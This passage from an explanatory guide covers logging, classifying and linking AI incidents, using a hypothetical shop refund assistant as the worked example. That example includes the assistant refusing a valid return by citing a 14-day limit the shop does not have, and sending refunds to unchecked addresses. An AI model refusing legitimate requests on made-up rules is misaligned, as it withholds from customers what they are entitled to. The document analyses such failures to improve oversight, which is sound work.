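Sorting reports into incidents takes editors' time, and two editors may disagree. Russo, Orlando and colleagues tested whether software could suggest the right incident for each report (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). They used 3,805 reports and 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database's snapshot of 28 October 2024, leaving out the issues.

Their program joins a report's title and text, and a trained model converts them into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program does the same for every incident, then ranks the incidents by how close their embeddings are to the report's. The researchers trained the model on 75% of the data, used 12.5% to adjust it, and tested it on the remaining 12.5%, or 475 reports.

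The best model put the right incident in the top three for 98.2% of the test reports, compared with 58.4% for a traditional keyword method. Using only titles reduced the best model's figure to 77.2%, which is a good reason to store the full text of every report. The length of the text made little difference.

Russo and colleagues also added the training reports in chronological order, in five batches, to imitate a growing database. Accuracy rose from 92.1% after the first batch to 95.3% after the last. They call the improvement consistent, but accuracy fell to 88.3% after the third batch, so the tool won't necessarily get better every month.

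These results support using the program to suggest matches, but not letting it merge reports on its own. The ranking scores imply that the right incident came first for roughly 95% of the reports, so automatic merging would misfile about one in 20. A more serious problem is that the program always ranks some incident first, even when a report describes a new one. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list, so the test doesn't show how well anyone could detect new incidents. For many of the test reports, the training data probably also included other reports about the same event, which would make the task easier than it is for breaking news. The researchers have not yet tried the program in the editors' daily work.

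Complaints to a company are harder to match by meaning than news articles are. Two customers who each lost a refund may write almost the same email about different events, while a customer and her bank may describe the same event in very different words. The company can usually use order numbers and chat logs instead to tell whether two complaints are about the same event.

### Merge and split rules for a company's own log

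The shop could define one incident as a refund request that the assistant mishandled and that led to harm, together with everything that followed. Near misses would use the same unit. The shop knows how many refund requests the assistant handles, so it can calculate a rate.

This unit is small for two reasons. First, the shop can always combine small records, but it can't split a large one if nobody saved the details. Second, each incident needs its own configuration snapshot, and a single record for "late refunds, March to October" might cover three versions of the model.

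A company whose agents work together would need a larger unit, such as one joint task. The Hugging Face breach would then be one incident, with "about 700" in a field for the number of agents involved. Every record should have fields for the incident's extent, including the number of people affected and the money lost, because readers can't work out either from the number of incidents.

With the unit settled, the shop can write down its rules:

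1. Store every complaint, alert and article as a report with its own number, and leave its text unchanged.
2. Merge reports that concern the same refund request. Compare order numbers, chats and times before comparing the wording.
3. Add later developments, such as a bank dispute or a lawsuit, to the existing incident.
4. Split a report that describes two wrongly handled requests, even if they came from the same customer.
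5. Group incidents under a campaign record if the same people caused them as part of one plan, and under a problem record if they share a weakness. Leave these group records out of the incident total.
6. If a report doesn't identify a request, leave it unassigned and ask for details.
7. Never reuse an incident number. If two records turn out to be the same incident, keep one and make the other number lead to it.
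8. Write down who merged or split a record, when and why.

Most of these rules adapt the practice of the two databases with human-written merge rules. Atherton and McGregor, for example, tell editors who are unsure whether a report belongs to an existing incident to keep the report and ask for a review rather than guess.

When employees can't decide whether two reports describe the same incident, they should usually keep two records. An unnecessary split inflates the count until somebody merges the records, but after a mistaken merge, the shop may repay one customer and close the record without realising there was a second.

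Logging each occurrence as a separate incident becomes impractical when a minor failure happens thousands of times. Suppose an outdated passage in the policy store makes the assistant misstate the return period in 4,000 chats. Most of those customers never wanted to return anything. The shop can open one problem record that counts and lists the affected chats, then open separate incidents for the customers who lost money.

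### Five complaints about the refund assistant

Suppose the shop has introduced the gift-card refunds described earlier, which can go to any email address, and five complaints then arrive within eight days. The incident log already has six entries, so the next one is I-07.

| Complaint | Received | What it says | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 October | Customer A's refund of 90 euros for a coffee grinder went out on 1 October as a gift-card code, to an address she doesn't know | Open I-07 |
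| 2 | 7 October | Customer B's refund of 120 euros for headphones went to an unknown address on 2 October. On 5 October the assistant refused to take back his 45-euro lamp, citing a 14-day limit | Split: open I-08 for the headphones and I-09 for the lamp |
| 3 | 8 October | Customer C mistyped her own address on 6 October, and a stranger spent the code for 60 euros | Open I-10 |
| 4 | 9 October | A bank disputes a payment of 90 euros that customer A made on 12 September | Merge into I-07 |
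| 5 | 10 October | A consumer helpline says "several" shoppers have lost gift-card refunds, but names nobody | Leave unassigned; ask for order numbers |

The bank's letter has the same order number as customer A's email, so it belongs to the same incident. A program that relied on wording or on a four-day window could easily have counted the letter as another incident, because it arrived six days after the email, gives the date of the purchase instead of the refund, and doesn't mention a gift card.

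Customer B's complaint needs splitting because the shop would have to investigate and repair the two failures separately. He was within the 30-day return period, so the assistant cited a rule that the shop doesn't have, which is a separate problem from the gift card. If the shop filed both failures under "customer B, gift card", it would probably send him a new code and forget the lamp.

The chat logs show that somebody logged in with the passwords of customers A and B and sent both codes to the same address, so I-07 and I-08 belong to one campaign. They remain separate incidents because each customer lost a different refund and the shop owes each of them money.

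Customer C's case isn't part of the campaign, since she mistyped her address and no thief was involved. It does go under the same problem record as the two thefts, because in all three cases the assistant sent a code to an address that nobody had checked. Editors of the AI Incident Database might disagree about whether I-10 is a variant of I-07, because a typing mistake and a theft are not obviously "substantially similar" causes. The shop can avoid that question, since sending codes only to the address in the customer's account would have prevented all three losses, as long as a thief couldn't change that address.

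The shop now has five complaints from or about three known customers, four incidents, one campaign and two recurring problems. The support manager needs the number of customers to plan the repayments. The developer can start from the two recurring problems. Anyone who asks how often the assistant goes wrong should get the number of incidents, four, along with the number of refund requests in the same period.

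The count of four may still be too low, because it includes only cases that somebody complained about. Suppose an employee searches the refund records for the thief's address and finds three more codes that went there on 3 October, whose owners haven't noticed yet. The shop opens I-11, I-12 and I-13. It now has seven incidents, five of them in the campaign, but still only five complaints. The helpline then replies with two order numbers, one belonging to customer A and the other to I-12. The fifth complaint becomes a report on both incidents, and the total stays at seven.

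## Classifying causes, harms and severity

The shop now has seven incidents and will want to group them. A single column called "category" is the easiest way, but a label in that column has to cover what happened, why it happened and how bad it was. Three of the October incidents show the problem:

| | I-07 | I-09 | I-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Gift-card refund went to a stranger | Assistant refused a valid return | Gift-card refund went to a stranger |
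| Why | Thief had the customer's password; nobody had checked the address | Not established | Customer mistyped her address; nobody had checked it |
| How bad | 90 euros lost | 45 euros withheld | 60 euros lost |

With one column, an employee might file I-07 under "fraud" and I-10 under "customer error". A developer who searches for misdirected refunds would then miss both. If the employee files both under "wrong recipient", the developer will find them, but nobody can count the cases that involved a stolen password. Separate columns make both the search and the count possible.

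*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts AI failures into six classes. Its author and an engineer at Meta separately labelled cases in which a model had invented legal advice or citations. The mechanism, hallucination, belonged in one class and the consequence, legal liability, in another. Both chose the class for the consequence. They agreed perfectly, but anyone who uses their labels to count hallucinations will miss these cases.

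### Coding one arrest in three taxonomies

A *taxonomy* is a defined set of categories for labelling records. The people who assign the labels are often called coders. A taxonomy lets people compare many cases, while the framework by Ezell and colleagues helps an investigator look for causes in one case.

The AI Incident Database lists Incident 72, from October 2017, on its *Palestinian Facebook users* page. A construction worker in the West Bank posted a picture of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as a call to attack or hurt people. According to a report in the database, police arrested him that day and questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake.

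*Adding structure to AI Harm* sets out a taxonomy of harms developed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists four elements that AI harm must have: (1) an entity that experienced (2) a harm event or issue that (3) can be directly linked to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. *Tangible* harm involves observable injury, loss or damage. CSET defines *intangible* harm as harm that cannot be observed directly or has no material or physical effect. Common categories include harm to physical health, financial loss, property damage, detrimental content, differential treatment, and violations of privacy, civil rights or democratic norms. Coders also record whether the harm occurred or only may occur.

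Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) is a taxonomy of causes. Pittaras and McGregor point out in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. Coders therefore mark each goal, technology and technical failure as *known*, meaning almost certain, or *potential*, meaning probable, and attach the text that supports it. They can usually tell from the news what a system was for, but not why it failed. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known goal, autonomous driving, has 37 incidents, while no potential goal has more than one. Among technical failures, "limited dataset" is a potential cause of 26 incidents and "distributional bias" of 25.

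MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks, has two taxonomies. The causal one records the *entity* responsible (AI, human or other), the *intent* (intentional, unintentional or other) and the *timing* (before deployment, after deployment or other). The domain taxonomy has seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity;
2. privacy and security;
3. misinformation;
4. malicious actors and misuse;
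5. human-computer interaction;
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms;
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The version on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page divides these into 23 subdomains. Someone who codes the arrest from the published reports might enter the following:

| Taxonomy | Code for the arrest | Reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CSET: AI harm | Yes | An identifiable man lost several hours of freedom because of a translation |
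| CSET: type of harm | Intangible; civil rights | No reported injury or financial loss, though some coders might call detention tangible |
| CSET: occurred or potential | Occurred | Police made the arrest |
| GMF: goal | Known: translation | The reports describe the task |
| GMF: technology | Potential: neural network | The reports don't describe the software |
| GMF: technical failure | Potential: limited dataset or generalization failure | A report mentions the large number of Arabic dialects |
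| MIT causal | AI; unintentional; after deployment | Police officers also chose to act on the translation |
| MIT domain | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | 3.1, false or misleading information, and 1.3, unequal performance across groups, also fit |

Three MIT subdomains could reasonably apply to the arrest, so a coder who may choose only one has to omit accurate information. Sidhu and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy as harm-oriented, but Mylius (2025) says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that it covers types of risk rather than types of harm and lacks specific categories for physical harm, financial loss and property damage. The arrest supports Mylius's reading, because none of the three subdomains records that a man was in custody. A log that uses the MIT domains needs separate fields for harm.

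### Who acted, and how the case came to light

The Agent Incident Registry has fields that matter more for AI agents. Kumar and colleagues record the causal role of the AI system, the route by which the event became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence:

| Field | Value | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| | AI was the target | 69 | 29 |
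| | Human acted on AI output | 36 | 31 |
| | Source only elicited a response | 2 | 0 |
| Disclosure route | Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| | Safety failure, with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| | Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| | Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry starts in 2022, so it doesn't include the arrest. But "human acted on AI output" would describe the arrest better than MIT's "AI", because police officers read the translation and decided what to do.

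The disclosure route explains most of the overall 38% share of records with realised harm. If researchers disclosed another 100 vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them, that share would fall to 31%, even though agents would be no safer. A company can include a similar field in its own log, with values such as "customer complaint", "employee check", "automatic alert" and "test".

Coders also flag records whose causal role is debatable, which makes it possible to check how much those records affect the results. When Kumar and colleagues left out all 113 flagged records, the share of agent-acted records with realised harm fell only from 33% to 32%. Assigning every flagged record in whichever direction moved the share most gave a range of 27% to 42%.

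### Severity needs two fields

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's records. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has a five-level severity scale, from 1 (Negligible) to 5 (Catastrophic), with Severe at level 4. Each incident gets a separate rating in each of 13 categories of harm, so one event can be Severe for privacy and Negligible for property.

Like FMEA ratings, the levels are ranks, so nobody should add or average them. Mylius also does not claim that the same level is equivalent across categories. A 1 means Negligible on the MIT scale but Catastrophic on the US military scale that the shop adapted, so a log should store the level's label and the name of the scale along with the number.

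*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cases against criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Two of the cases, non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated them as severe. The scale had no way to combine ratings across categories, and its descriptions fitted distress and loss of dignity poorly. The tracker now has a category for psychological harm, which its original ten categories lacked, but a rule based only on the highest rating can still miss harm spread across several of them.

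Actual and potential severity need separate fields because they can differ widely. One of the ten cases was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3, and the potential harm if someone had exploited the exposure at 4 to 5. In a log with only one severity field, a 2 would probably lead managers to ignore a dangerous weakness, while a 5 would make readers think a catastrophe had happened.

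CSET's first taxonomy used the same severity ratings for actual harm and near misses. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, "Severe" covers events in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A separate field distinguishes harm from near misses, but coders marked it "unclear" for 44 of 100 incidents, so the severity ratings for those 44 may describe harm that never occurred.

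For I-07, the shop would enter an actual loss of 90 euros, which is Negligible on its scale. The potential severity is Marginal, as in H-01, because a thief with enough stolen passwords could repeat the fraud. The coder should write this scenario beside the rating. A coder can imagine almost any failure ending in disaster, so the shop should limit the scenario to the same failure, with the safeguards that were in place, in circumstances that could plausibly arise.

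### One standard schema or several taxonomies

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, argue that incident databases should share a schema, or list of fields. They found that the AI Incident Database had no field for the affected sector or the name of the AI application, that AIAAIC had none for the affected parties, and that neither had fields for severity, causes or software version. Their schema has 30 fields, four of which hold confidential details about the submission. They add a taxonomy for critical digital infrastructure, such as telecommunications and energy.

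If everyone adopted the schema, a researcher could combine records from several databases and countries without recoding them. Recoding thousands of records is slow, and some missing facts cannot be recovered later.

The drawback of a shared taxonomy is that everyone has to accept the same categories, including the poor ones. The four causes of failure in Agarwal and Nene's taxonomy are AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI error. None of them fits the refund for the late lamp well, which the model paid despite having the correct date. The taxonomy also lists "predictive maintenance failure" as a type of incident and "predictive maintenance error" as a cause, which mixes up what happened and why. Agarwal and Nene designed these categories for other industries, which is a problem for a standard meant to spread from one sector to the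 next. They also did not test whether two people would choose the same labels.

The AI Incident Database, by contrast, names CSET, GMF and MIT on its *List of taxonomies* page and leaves each taxonomy to the people who contributed it. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this policy to the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, as the three defensible subdomains for the arrest suggest. They consider multiple taxonomies less harmful than multiple definitions of an incident, because legal duties depend on the definition.

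However, each taxonomy has to be applied to the incidents separately, and Sidhu and colleagues note that none covers the whole database. A researcher who wants to know which technical failures cause which harms can use only the incidents that have both GMF and CSET codes. The AI Incident Database tries to limit this problem through its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025). It prefers contributors who will maintain a taxonomy and keep applying it, and it asks for category identifiers and, ideally, a way to map the categories to those of other taxonomies.

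Much of this dispute would disappear if databases recorded facts separately from judgements. Dates, versions, affected parties and amounts of money can have the same fields in every database. Causes and risk domains can go in separate layers, each labelled with the taxonomy, its version and the name of the person who applied it. This takes more columns, but adopting a new theory of what causes AI failures would no longer require a new database.

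### Testing whether two people choose the same label

Suppose two employees label 100 records as "minor" or "serious" without seeing each other's answers:

| | Second employee: minor | Second employee: serious |
|---|---|---|
| First employee: minor | 70 | 10 |
| First employee: serious | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 records, which sounds good. But each of them used "minor" 80 times. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "minor" for 64% of records (0.8 × 0.8) and "serious" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* removes this chance agreement. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

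kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each employee had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The table shows that the employees agreed on only 10 of the 30 records that at least one of them called serious, and these are the records the shop most needs to find.

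Percent agreement is even less informative for MIT's timing field, because the AI Incident Database had labeled 958 of its 988 coded incidents "post-deployment". Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 94% of the time.

For ordered categories such as severity, a *weighted kappa* penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

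Published measures of agreement between reviewers range from barely better than chance to perfect. At the low end, two reviewers classified ten incidents for the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) tested agreement on 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. Kappa was 0.58 for whether an incident carried a worst-case risk. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but it would make sense for people to agree less about what might have happened than about what did. That is another reason to keep potential severity in its own field.

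*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports much higher kappas of 0.921 for symptoms, 0.930 for root causes and 0.893 for how engineers dealt with the incident. The researchers had internal records rather than news articles, which probably helped. They also labelled in several rounds and adopted the best result, so someone new to the categories would be unlikely to do as well. The perfect kappa in *Evaluation Blindness* comes from only 20 incidents. Two people who agree 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20.

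These figures can't show which taxonomy is best, because the records, coders and categories all differ. The shop should run its own test on perhaps 50 records and calculate kappa for each field. The employees can then discuss the records they disagreed on and rewrite the definitions. They need new records for the next test, because reusing the old ones would measure how well they remember the discussion.

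### Classifying with language models

A public database with thousands of reports may not have enough people to classify them. The tool Mylius built for the MIT tracker calls a language model twice. In the first call, the model summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns the risk categories. In the second, it rates severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, so a person can check it for mistakes. If the taxonomy changes, the tool can reclassify the whole database.

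In early spot-checks, severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The tracker's June 2026 pilot compared eight models' labels with those its two reviewers settled on after discussing their disagreements. Several models matched the settled labels on severity, domain and cause at least as closely as the reviewers matched each other.

For severity, the human score to beat is a kappa of only 0.31. The comparison also favours the models, because they were scored against a consensus that two people had already corrected, while the human score measures agreement between those two people before any correction. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team added five clarifications to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies, but the team tested it on the same ten incidents it had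 used to write the clarifications. The team plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

The pilot also measured how often a model repeated its own answer over three runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 94% and Haiku 4.5 averaged 69%, although Haiku was among the best at matching the consensus on severity. A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so a log needs measurements of both consistency and agreement with the consensus.

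Having several models label each incident can help identify doubtful labels. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to independently assign 6,639 incidents to one of 20 security categories or to "out of scope", and treated unanimity as a sign of confidence. People can then concentrate on the incidents where the models disagree. They should still check some unanimous labels, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

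*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could identify actions to repair the harm in a sample of 200 AIAAIC incidents. The model matched human coders 87% of the time on the actions and 79% on who was responsible for them. Neither figure is adjusted for chance agreement. The shop doesn't need a model to label seven incidents, but it might use one to sort several thousand complaints. It should then store the model and prompt version with every label, as it would store the name of an employee who assigned one.

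### New versions, "other" and missing values

Old labels can become misleading when categories change. CSET's first taxonomy rated a system's autonomy as high, medium or low. The second uses levels 1 to 3, with 1 as the *most* autonomous, so a newcomer could easily read the scale backwards. The MIT tracker went from 10 categories of harm to 13, but its *Incident view* page still describes 10. A record may have no rating for psychological harm only because it is older than that category.

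A new version of the taxonomy or classifier can also create an apparent trend. Malicious actors account for 29% of the 988 incidents with MIT codes in the AI Incident Database, but 38% of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker data that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses. Misuse may have grown, people may have reported it more often, or the classifier may have changed. Recoding a sample of old incidents with the current classifier would test the last explanation. Coders should keep the old labels alongside the new ones and record the taxonomy version for both.

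As a taxonomy becomes outdated, coders put more records under "other". Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now go there in a taxonomy of AI methods that predates transformers, the design behind today's language models. The Agent Incident Registry has 113 of its 487 records (23%) under "other" for how the event began. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports an even poorer fit for a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents: 9,629 of the 23,994 labels assigned (40%) needed new subcategories. Kumar and colleagues keep the original description alongside the broad category, which lets coders sort the "other" records later. The shop could do the same and review its categories whenever "other" exceeds, say, 10% of new records.

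"Other" should never double as a label for missing information. In place of blanks, the log needs at least five separate values:

| Value | Meaning | Example from the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Somebody checked and found nothing | No injury in I-10 |
| Unknown | Somebody looked, but the evidence doesn't settle it | Why the assistant cited a 14-day limit in I-09 |
| Not assessed | Nobody has looked yet | Potential severity of an incident opened this morning |
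| Not applicable | The question makes no sense for this record | Gift-card address for a refused return |
| Other | The answer is known, but no category fits | Gift-card supplier went bankrupt before the customer could spend the code |

The MIT tracker's "Negligible" combines the first two with real but trivial harm, since it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. *Safe by Benchmark* handles gaps more carefully. For 112 of its 1,331 incidents, the reports contained too little information to assign a category of internal harm, so the paper excludes those incidents from the counts for that field but keeps them in its analysis of failure modes.

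Blank fields can be most misleading in records of safeguards. Kumar and colleagues had to code safeguard performance as unknown for 390 of their 487 records. Counting those 390 as failures, without evidence, would put the safeguard failure rate at 80% or more.

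## Linking incidents to hazards, safeguards and changes

After the October complaints, the shop's incident log contains seven incidents, and in six of them a refund reached the wrong person. The hazard log still lists that hazard, H-01, as closed. Someone who reads only one log won't notice the contradiction, so the shop needs to store links between the records.

### Six records and four links

| Record | What it describes | Example |
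|---|---|---|
| Report | One complaint, alert or article, as received | R-23: customer A's email of 3 October |
| Incident | One mishandled refund request that led to harm | I-07: customer A's 90-euro refund went to a thief |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm | H-01: assistant can send a refund to someone other than the buyer |
| Safeguard | One measure, with its owner and test results | S-01: refund tool pays only to the original payment method |
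| Configuration | The versions and settings in force together | C-03: February model, system prompt 7, refund tool 3 |
| Change | One decision to alter the system, and who approved it | CH-05: marketing adds gift-card refunds, September |

A safeguard needs its own record because it may protect against several hazards, and its owner shouldn't have to copy each test result into the entry for each of those hazards. Each change also needs its own record because a configuration shows which versions were running but not who decided to run them or why.

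Four kinds of link connect these records:

| Link | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| is evidence of | Report to incident; incident to hazard | R-23 is evidence of I-07, and I-07 is evidence of H-01 |
| was not stopped by | Incident to safeguard | I-07 was not stopped by S-01 |
| was changed by | Configuration or safeguard to change | C-02 was changed by CH-05, which produced C-03 |
| recurs in | Hazard to configuration | H-01, closed under C-02, recurs in C-03 |

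Each incident should also name the configuration in which it occurred, and each safeguard the hazards it is meant to control.

Each "was not stopped by" link needs a recorded reason, because different reasons call for different repairs. S-01 didn't apply to I-07 because a gift-card code doesn't go to the original payment method. A second safeguard, S-02, which limits the order lookup to the logged-in customer's orders, worked as designed, but the thief had logged in as the customer. Neither case involved a defect in the safeguard's code.

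Near misses need the opposite link, "was stopped by". Kumar and colleagues note that public sources seldom report controls that work. A company that links safeguards only to incidents creates the same gap in its own log. For example, if employees approved three bad refunds but stopped forty others, a log that includes only the three makes human approval look like a poor safeguard.

### Many-to-many links and permanent identifiers

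The consumer helpline's complaint concerns both I-07 and I-12, and I-07 has two other reports. I-07 is evidence of H-01 and also of H-03, the hazard that a stranger can read a customer's order history, since the thief could see everything customer A had bought. If the incident log has a single column for the hazard, an employee has to leave one of them out. H-01 has six incidents, and S-02 protects against both hazards.

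The UK Ministry of Defence expects hazard log reports to show many-to-many relationships. Its standard software, Cassandra, lets users link any number of hazards to any number of accidents. A small company can do the same in a spreadsheet with an extra sheet for links. Each row of that sheet gives the identifiers of the two linked entries, the type of link, the date and the name of the person who made it.

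The rule against reusing incident numbers applies to every kind of record, because a link contains only identifiers. If the shop reused H-02, the number of its closed entry on wrong-currency refunds, for a new hazard, the head of operations would appear to have accepted the new risk before anyone had identified it. The spreadsheet would show no error.

Identifiers from different organisations can also collide. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes numbers such as ASH-2025-0023 for AI safety hazards, but no central body assigns them. Each organisation would issue its own, and the paper concedes that these could overlap and cause confusion. The shop should keep a vendor's hazard number in a separate field, together with the vendor's name.

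### Match an existing hazard or open a new one

The main rule is that every incident or near miss must be linked to an existing hazard or to a new hazard entry. The UK Ministry of Defence wants teams to use records of accidents, incidents and near misses to keep their risk assessments valid, so teams need to do more than link each incident to the right hazard.

The shop can match an incident to a hazard by looking for the last condition it controlled before the harm, as it does when it writes a hazard entry. In both I-07 and I-10, the assistant could send a refund to an unchecked email address. H-01 describes the same condition with a bank account. Both incidents match H-01, and the administrator adds gift-card codes to its description and stolen passwords to its causes.

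I-09, in which the assistant refused a valid return by citing a 14-day limit, matches no entry in the hazard log. The log covers payments to the wrong person but not wrongful refusals, so the team opens H-06 for it. The team's FMEA worksheet already had a row for citing a rule that the shop doesn't have, but nobody had carried it over to the hazard log. The shop should now compare the rest of the worksheet with the log, which is quicker than holding another meeting to think of hazards.

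The result of the match is also a verdict on the earlier assessment:

| Result | What it suggests about the assessment | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Open hazard, about as frequent and severe as expected | No sign of an error so far | Add the incident to the count |
| Open hazard, but more frequent or severe | Team underestimated the risk | Revise the rating and obtain a new acceptance |
| Open hazard, but a cause that nobody listed | Right hazard, incomplete analysis | Add the cause and check whether the safeguards cover it |
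| Closed hazard | Closure relied on something that was untrue or has changed | Reopen the entry and find the assumption |
| Hazard closed as "not considered credible" | Team dismissed a real possibility | Reopen it and review others closed for the same reason |
| No match; a recent change created the hazard | Assessment may have been right for the old system | Open an entry and find out why nobody reviewed the change |
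| No match; the hazard was there from the start | Search for hazards missed it, or somebody left it out of the log | Open an entry and look for similar gaps |

The first row is easy to forget after a bad week. If the shop accepted a risk expecting two incidents a year and has had two, the assessment was not wrong, though the shop still owes the customers their money and may decide to do more.

The six misdirected refunds belong in the fourth row. Since S-01 doesn't cover gift cards, the shop reopens H-01 and restores its initial rating of 3B, Serious. The acceptance signed on 12 March was for refund tool version 2 and doesn't extend to version 3. Hazard records should also inform incident investigations. AcqNotes (2017), a reference guide to US defence procurement, explains that when the military investigates a serious mishap, the programme office has to supply an analysis of the hazards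 that contributed to it.

*Blueprints of Trust* illustrates these links with an invented health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users ask about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team assigns the hazard a number, ASH-2025-0142, and engineers change a guardrail and the system prompt. The next version of the chatbot's public documentation lists the hazard, the altered components and the incident report together. The team identifies the problem as a new variant of a known hazard, but the changelog does not link to the older entry, so anyone who looks up the known hazard would miss its latest occurrence. The changelog also gives no test result for the fix.

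### Links in public databases

Outside companies, incident and hazard records are mostly kept separate. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared three public incident databases and also considered public catalogues that describe AI systems before anything has gone wrong. They concluded that existing databases "fail to make links between proactive and retroactive documentation". A reader can learn that a system failed, but not whether its owner had described that risk beforehand. Turri and Dzombak also wanted databases to record changes to a system over time, such as retraining or new data, because these are essential to understanding how it fails.

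Their finding largely still holds. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a May 2026 talk at a workshop of NIST, the US standards agency, Turri (2026) still listed links between government registries of AI systems and incident reports as an opportunity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise calls for clearer links between incident reports and concrete measures against the risks. *Blueprints of Trust* found that published system cards did not mention incidents remedied in the current release.

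Some newer projects link incidents and risks, but by category or resemblance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) presents a web tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents for the same category side by side. The Initiative describes it as a prototype that also connects mitigations. A user can find privacy incidents next to privacy risks, but the shared category doesn't show whether the developer of a particular system had foreseen its failure.

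Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted about 3,000 distinct risks from nearly 460,000 model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, and compared them with real incidents from the AI Incident Database. The model cards concentrated on technical issues such as bias and safety. This comparison can show what developers as a group tend to overlook, but not what a particular developer overlooked about a particular system.

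*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a program that ranks past incidents by their estimated relevance to a new product. The program compares 2,034 incidents with 10,443 products on features such as technology, setting and users, and on how similar their texts are. In 86.2% of comparisons, a language model preferred the program's suggestions to those of a generic baseline. But a language model had also supplied the relevance scores used in training, so the result doesn't show that the suggested incidents predict what will go wrong. Tang and colleagues added safeguards to the features only after a study with 21 users. Safeguards probably matter a great deal here, because an incident in which one shop's tool approved late refunds is unlikely to recur at a shop whose tool checks dates.

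An organisation that runs a system has both its hazard log and its incidents, so it can make the direct link that outsiders can't.

### Re-estimating how often a hazard causes harm

Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry can't be used to calculate failure rates, because public disclosures don't show how much anyone used the agents. The shop knows how many sessions its assistant has handled, so it can use incidents to correct the frequency in a hazard entry.

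When the shop opens H-06, the support manager estimates that wrongful refusals will cost customers money in 2 of every 100,000 sessions. She bases this on tests and old chats and isn't very sure of it, so she gives it the weight of 50,000 sessions, as if she had already watched that many and seen one incident. Over the next 200,000 sessions, the shop logs six such incidents.

The new estimate adds incidents to incidents and sessions to sessions:

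(1 + 6)/(50,000 + 200,000) = 7/250,000, or 2.8 per 100,000 sessions.

The six incidents alone would give a rate of 3 per 100,000. The new estimate falls between that and the original estimate of 2, but is closer to 3 because the real sessions have four times the weight of the manager's guess.

Statisticians call this a *gamma-Poisson* estimate. A Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing any particular number of incidents if they occur independently and at a constant rate. A gamma distribution describes how uncertain someone is about that rate. If the starting estimate is worth *α* incidents in *β* sessions, and *k* incidents follow in *n* sessions, the uncertainty about the rate is again a gamma distribution, with the mean

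(*α* + *k*)/(*β* + *n*).

Here *α* is 1, because 2 incidents per 100,000 sessions is one incident in 50,000 sessions. If the assumptions are right, the distribution also gives a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 1.1 and 5.2 per 100,000.

One doubtful assumption is that the shop hears about every incident. A customer who reads that the return period is 14 days may simply believe it. Suppose only a third of the incidents come to light. In 200,000 sessions, the shop would then expect to see as many incidents as it would in 66,667 sessions with full reporting. If *r* is the share reported, the formula becomes

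(*α* + *k*)/(*β* + *rn*) = 7/(50,000 + 66,667), or 6.0 per 100,000,

with a range of about 2.4 to 11.2. It might seem simpler to multiply the six incidents by three and enter 18. That gives 7.6, with a narrower range, because it treats twelve guessed incidents as if somebody had observed them.

The reporting share therefore matters more than the support manager's first guess. To measure it, an employee can check a random sample of refusals against the policy and count how many of the wrongly refused customers had complained. In the gift card case, customers had reported only three of the six misdirected refunds before an employee searched the records.

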